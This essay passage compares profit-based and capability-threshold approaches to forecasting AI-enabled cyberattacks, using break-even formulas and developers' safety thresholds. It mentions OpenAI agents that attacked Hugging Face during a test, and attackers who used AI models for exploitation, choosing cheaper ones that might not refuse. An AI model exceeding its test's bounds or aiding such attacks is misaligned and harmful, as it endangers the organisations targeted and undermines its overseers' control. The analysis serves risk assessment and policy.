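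Investigators often find it harder to identify an attacker than to establish that the attacker used AI. SOCRadar had medium confidence in its account of the operator's role and motive but low confidence about who the operator was. TrendAI couldn't tell which AI models the three attackers it studied had used.

AI companies can see some attacks that victims and investigators miss. Anthropic found that attackers had used Claude for scouting, exploitation and data theft, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026). But an attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no records with the model's developer. If more attackers do this, AI companies will see a smaller share of attacks, even if the total grows.

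## Does profit predict the spread of AI attacks better than capability thresholds?

AI developers test models for dangerous hacking skills before releasing them. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The reasoning is that attacks will spread once models can carry them out or greatly help a novice do so. Similarly, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier expected AI to make rare expertise widely available and give average criminals "an outsized advantage". The break-even equation suggests profit as the predictor instead, because an attack that anyone can carry out may still lose money.

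If the capability view is right, a given kind of attack should become common within months of the first widely available model that can carry it out, regardless of how much it earns. Later price cuts should make little difference.

If the profit view is right, attacks should stay rare as long as they lose money, however capable the models are. They should increase when tokens get cheaper, patching slows down or stolen money becomes easier to launder, even if models don't improve.

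### How ability enters the profit equation

An attacker breaks even when ρ · S · w · (m · V − k) equals c. A model's ability to build working exploits is S. If S is zero, the attacker loses c on every attempt, so some ability is necessary. Solving for S gives the lowest success rate at which an attack pays:

S* = c / (ρ · w · (m · V − k))

The table uses the earlier example, in which 0.2% of targets have a suitable flaw and half of those flaws are still open when the agent finishes.

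| Net income per usable break-in | S* at $3 per attempt | S* at $0.30 | S* at $0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Impossible (200%) | 20% | 2% |
| $6,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $60,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

A model that succeeds 10% of the time is profitable only against the richest of these targets when an attempt costs $3, but against all of them when an attempt costs $0.03. If collecting the money costs more than the attacker receives (k is greater than m · V), the attacker loses money even if the model always succeeds.

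Better models can also improve the other terms. They may need fewer tokens, finish before the owner installs a patch, or negotiate with victims. A model that replaces a hired expert lowers c even if it succeeds no more often. The two views therefore often predict the same thing when a new model appears. They are easier to tell apart when prices, patching or payments change while the models stay the same.

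### How AI developers define their cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the capability thresholds of six members, all large AI developers. Most of these thresholds cover two abilities: helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing a whole attack without human help. The forum explains that companies prefer capability thresholds because ability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than the computing power used in training.

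| Policy | Cyber threshold | Does it use cost? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Only indirectly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | No |
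| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Makes complete attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper, or cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Yes |
| Google, April 2026 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in its main safety policy | – |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts lower barriers to entry for attackers as a risk, which is close to an economic test but includes no monetary figure. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

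Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used cost in both of its cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind explained that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but that automation would make this much cheaper. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to focus on the most serious threats. By January 2026, the cyber threshold no longer mentioned cost, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the new wording. Google's assessors could still consider profit, because expected harm depends partly on how often attacks happen, but the definition doesn't require them to.

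The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement.

Google and Anthropic both use cost to decide whether a model has automated AI research. Google's threshold requires a model to do the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable total cost. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold by replacing the company's entire research staff for no more than five times what the staff costs. The companies presumably include cost because nobody would replace researchers with a model that costs a hundred times as much. A criminal choosing between an agent and a hired hacker would make the same comparison.

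Of the other thresholds the forum lists, one of Meta's is closest to the break-even equation. It covers models that can reliably exploit serious zero-days in popular software before defenders find and patch them, so it depends on both w and S.

Google DeepMind's old threshold of a tenfold cost reduction would have been an imperfect guide to profit. In the earlier example, a successful attack costs $8,000, with $6,000 spent on the search and $2,000 on collecting the money. Even if a model made the search free, the total would fall only fourfold, to $2,000, and the model would not reach the threshold. Yet the break-even value would drop from $16,000 to $4,000, which would expose many smaller victims. Conversely, an attack that costs 100 times what it earns would still lose money after a tenfold cost reduction.

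### Measuring the cost of each stage

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed way to include cost in evaluations. They divided an attack into stages and looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that had taken attackers the most time, skill or money. Evaluators would then test how much a model reduces the time, skill or money those stages require. The researchers distinguished between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

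The Frontier Model Forum also recommends bottleneck assessments. In its version, evaluators check whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as planning an attack or writing malware, but they don't have to put a price on the improvement.

To price the stages correctly, evaluators also need to know how often attackers get past each one, because every failure wastes the money spent up to that point. For an attack with three stages, with costs C₁, C₂ and C₃ and chances of success s₁, s₂ and s₃,

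cost per completed attack = C₁ / (s₁ · s₂ · s₃) + C₂ / (s₂ · s₃) + C₃ / s₃

The table shows an invented example.

| Stage | Cost per try | Chance of success | Spending per completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a target for a flaw | $1 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Building an exploit | $20 | 50% | $200 |
| Moving through the network and collecting the money | $2,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $11,200 |

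A tenfold cut in the price of searching saves this attacker $900, or 8%. Doubling the chance of success in the last stage saves $5,600, because the attacker then needs half as many flaws, exploits and break-ins for each payment. Evaluators who measured only how cheaply a model finds flaws would miss most of the possible savings.

### Where the predictions differ

An attack can be profitable and still earn less than attackers' current methods. A test of relative profit therefore compares an AI attack's profit with that of the attacker's best alternative rather than with zero.

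| Kind of attack | Capability view | Profit view | Relative profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, but loses money | Spreads | Stays rare | Stays rare |
| Pays and needs little skill | Changes little, because people could already do it | Spreads as costs fall | Spreads among attackers with nothing better to do |
| Pays, but less than existing methods | Spreads | Spreads | Stays rare among established attackers |
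| Loses money, but serves a state | Spreads | Stays rare | Stays rare |

The 2025 search of browser extensions was possible but too expensive. The break-ins to over 600 firewalls with weak passwords needed so little skill that any patient person could have tried the passwords. OpenAI's threshold for automating whole attacks would not have covered these break-ins, because it applies only to reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold for cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations would have covered this kind of campaign, but the company had dropped it by the time Amazon reported the break-ins.

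### The relative-profit test

Most attackers are short of something, such as skilled people, negotiators or money mules. Let H be the amount of this resource that an attacker has in a year, and let π be the profit from each unit of it. If F is the yearly cost of setting up and running the new method, the attacker switches when

H · (π_AI − π_old) > F

Suppose a ransomware gang's negotiators can handle 100 victims a year, and it buys access to each victim's network from a broker at the average price of $439. If an AI agent could provide equally good access for $50, about what the cheaper 2026 campaigns spent on models per break-in, the gang would save $389 per victim, or $38,900 a year. It wouldn't switch if it had to pay an engineer more than that to look after the agents. If it collects $148,000 per victim, as in the earlier example, switching would increase its income by less than 0.3%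 even if it didn't need an engineer.

The brokers have much more to gain, because access is all they sell. A broker who spends $300 to get into a network and sells the access for $439 makes $139. If an agent gets in for $50, the broker makes $389, at least until rivals cut their prices. Once they do, a gang's costs can fall even if the gang doesn't use AI itself. The recent fall in the price of access is consistent with this, although AI is only one of the explanations Darkweb IQ gave. Even with cheaper access, the gang can't negotiate with more than 100 victims.

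For a newcomer, the alternative to crime may be a job. Murphy and Stone point out that well-paid software jobs require many of the same skills as hacking, so crime attracts more people with these skills in countries with few such jobs. If someone who could earn $60 an hour spends 65 hours supervising agents, the attack has to bring in $3,900 more than its other costs to be worth the time. If better agents reduce the supervision to one hour, the attack has to bring in only $60 more. Agents that need less supervision could therefore attract more newcomers than cheaper tokens would.

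If relative profit drives adoption, brokers, newcomers and people who attack neglected targets should adopt AI agents before established gangs do. The evidence so far is mixed. In TrendAI's three cases, the experienced attacker used AI only to write tools and scripts, which fits this prediction. But ransomware affiliates have already used agents to attack an estimated 62 organisations. Affiliates carry out the break-ins themselves, so a shortage of working hours may limit them more than a shortage of negotiators.

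### Evidence from attackers' behaviour

The oldest support for the profit view is Florêncio and Herley's argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that many feasible attacks stay rare because they lose money on average. This protects even people who would have fallen victim to them.

Companies seem to have benefited in the same way. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, a second login step. Most of them still escaped serious attacks.

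Murphy and Stone partly attribute the scarcity of attacks before AI to a lack of economic incentive, but they also mention the small number of trained attackers and the fear of arrest. The capability view would also predict few attacks when few people have the skill, so the scarcity doesn't show whether profit or capability is the better predictor.

The research by Allodi, Massacci and Williams on attackers who keep using old exploits is better evidence for relative profit, because these attackers could have built new exploits but chose not to. Their model implies that attackers would replace exploits sooner if new ones were cheaper. Suppose an exploit earns $100,000 a year when it is new, its income halves every year, and the attacker replaces it once its yearly income has fallen by the price of a new one. If a new exploit costs $75,000, the attacker waits two years, about as long as Allodi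 and Massacci found in practice. If it costs $7,500, the attacker waits only about six weeks.

Attackers don't seem to be using many more exploits, though they should be if AI has made exploits ten times cheaper. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and the number they exploited within a month of publication hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Yet by July, agents could write working exploits for most of the published flaws in Quantro's test at a median cost of $2.83.

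This is a problem for both views, because models had the ability and, at that price, an exploit pays for itself if it gives attackers access to one extra machine worth $3. One explanation is that building exploits was no longer the main expense, and attackers lacked the time or people to make use of more victims. Another is that the count ends in June and leaves out the number of victims per exploited flaw, which would be a better test.

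Attackers seem to respond to changes in profit that have nothing to do with AI models. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 22% with stolen credentials. In the 2026 report, exploitation had risen to 31%, which Verizon's researchers attributed more to slow patching, which raises w, than to AI. However, Verizon examines a different set of breaches each year, and the ranking of the two methods varies by source. Mandiant's 2025 figures already put exploitation far ahead of stolen credentials, at 33% to 16%.

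The dates of smart contract hacks don't show whether profit or capability better predicts the spread of AI attacks, because the two appeared too close together. A1 could exploit most of its test contracts by July 2025, and GPT-5 made a small simulated profit from live contracts in October. PeckShield counted 16 hacks in January 2026 and around 40 a month from April to June. If AI caused that increase, it came six to eleven months after A1's results and three to eight months after the simulated profit. But a real thief used one of the two flaws GPT-5 found within four days of its discovery, so some attackers may not have lagged at all.

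The choice of targets is more informative. If models had only become more capable, attacks on new and old contracts should have risen by similar amounts. In CertiK's figures for the first half of 2026, thefts from old contracts rose far more steeply than thefts from new ones. This fits the profit view better, even if part of the rise reflects the growing number of old contracts.

The dates of the 2026 campaigns fit the capability view fairly well, but they also fit the profit view. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). By August 2026, it had classified earlier models as High (Tarre, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, 2026). Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about half a year, and most of the known campaigns came to light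 after June. The dates also fit the profit view because the cost of a given level of ability was falling steeply.

The attackers' behavior fits the profit view better. Most attacked online shops, machines with weak passwords or software with published flaws, and few targeted the well-defended critical systems that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. The attacker who stole card numbers from payment companies used DeepSeek models, which cost far less than the leading closed ones. Price may not have been the only reason for that choice, since a closed model might have refused to help.

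### The case for capability thresholds

Developers can test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed in August 2026 that, after a few days of testing and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. Google also has an alert threshold that comes before its critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. A count of real attacks would have come too late to inform either assessment. Such a count could also miss sudden progress. Axios reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

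These tests also have weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models may have seen the solutions to hacking exercises during training, that simulated networks may have no defenders, and that developers haven't agreed on how much help to a novice counts as "significant". But in the same tests, developers could easily record what each success cost, as Kassianik and colleagues did, and publish c with S.

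Attackers' revenue is much harder to estimate. If estimates of ρ, w and m could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the break-even value could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to eight times it, even before considering k. No company could base a release decision on such a figure alone. But capability thresholds avoid this uncertainty only by leaving out revenue, which still affects how many attacks happen. The revenue terms also describe victims and criminals more than models, so researchers could estimate them once and reuse the estimates for every new model.

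States may attack without expecting any income, as did the Chinese group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. A profit calculation can't predict how much a spy agency will pay for a secret. Cost still matters to states because their budgets and staff are limited. Murphy and Stone describe how Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax in 2017. The hackers used a flaw that had been public for two months, which cost much less than finding a new one would have.

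The risk of a single disastrous attack is probably the best reason to keep capability thresholds, because an attack's income may not indicate how much harm it does. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that the US attributed to North Korea, spread ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000. The attackers may still have made a profit, since they used a leaked exploit that had cost them nothing.

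Large numbers of ordinary attacks can do as much damage, though. Pogorelec reports that ransomware gangs claimed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. If each victim lost $1.7 million, the average recovery cost given by Sophos, their losses would total $4.8 billion. This is probably too high, because many of the victims are likely to be smaller than the organisations Sophos surveyed, but even half that amount each quarter would exceed WannaCry's losses within a year.

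Capability thresholds also leave out price, which profit calculations include. Under Google's policy, a new version of a model needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, but a price cut alone doesn't require one. If a model's price falls by 90%, attacks that used to lose money may become profitable without a new safety assessment being required.

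The thresholds may also look like worse predictors than they are. When a model reaches one, its developer adds safeguards or restricts access, so the expected attacks may never happen. A fair test would have to use open-weight models, because their developers can't restrict them after release.

Profit seems more useful than capability thresholds for predicting which ordinary organisations criminals will attack and which tools they will use. Thresholds are more useful for deciding whether to release a model and for anticipating rare, severe attacks.

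### What a profit-based indicator would track

A profit-based indicator could divide the expected income from an attempt by its cost:

profit ratio = ρ · S · w · (m · V − k) / c

Attacks are profitable when the ratio is above 1. Analysts would need a separate ratio for each kind of target, because an average across banks and corner shops would not be accurate for either.

| Input | Possible measurement |
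|---|---|
| Hit rate (ρ · S) and attempt cost (c) | Regular tests of the cheapest model without effective safeguards, on randomly chosen software that the testers may lawfully examine |
| Open-window chance (w) | How quickly owners of that software install patches |
| Value and collection share (V and m) | Payments recorded by insurers, incident response companies and blockchain analysts |
| Cost per success (k) | What criminals pay for negotiation and laundering |
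| The attacker's alternatives | Prices of stolen passwords, network access and ready-made exploits |

The indicator could give some warning. Suppose a kind of attack has a ratio of 0.1, so it earns a tenth of what it costs. If the cost of an attempt falls five- to tenfold a year and nothing else changes, the attack will become profitable in 12 to 17 months. This kind of forecast doesn't work for attacks where collecting the money costs more than the victims pay, because their ratio would stay below zero however cheap attempts became.

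Competition could make the indicator misleading. If attackers keep entering the business until the last of them only breaks even, the ratio will fall back to about 1 when attacks are most common. An analyst who saw it drop from 5 to 1 might conclude that the danger had passed. Analysts would therefore also have to track the number of victims and estimate what an attack would have earned before rivals arrived.

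A few large payouts can also distort the ratio, as the Uranium contract distorted the average value of A1's exploits. Using the median payout would avoid this, but attackers hoping for a very large payout may ignore it.

A ratio above 1 also isn't enough to predict the number of attacks, which depends on how many people are willing to break the law and how many victims they can handle. If agents make attackers harder to identify, as Murphy and Stone expect, more people may take the risk even if the ratio stays the same. Police identify attackers partly from their habits, such as the hours they work and the malware they reuse, and agents may leave fewer of these traces.

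A detailed public version of the indicator would help attackers choose targets. Publishing only broad categories, several months late, would reduce that risk but also give small organisations less warning. Even a complete indicator would have missed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test, because they weren't trying to make money.
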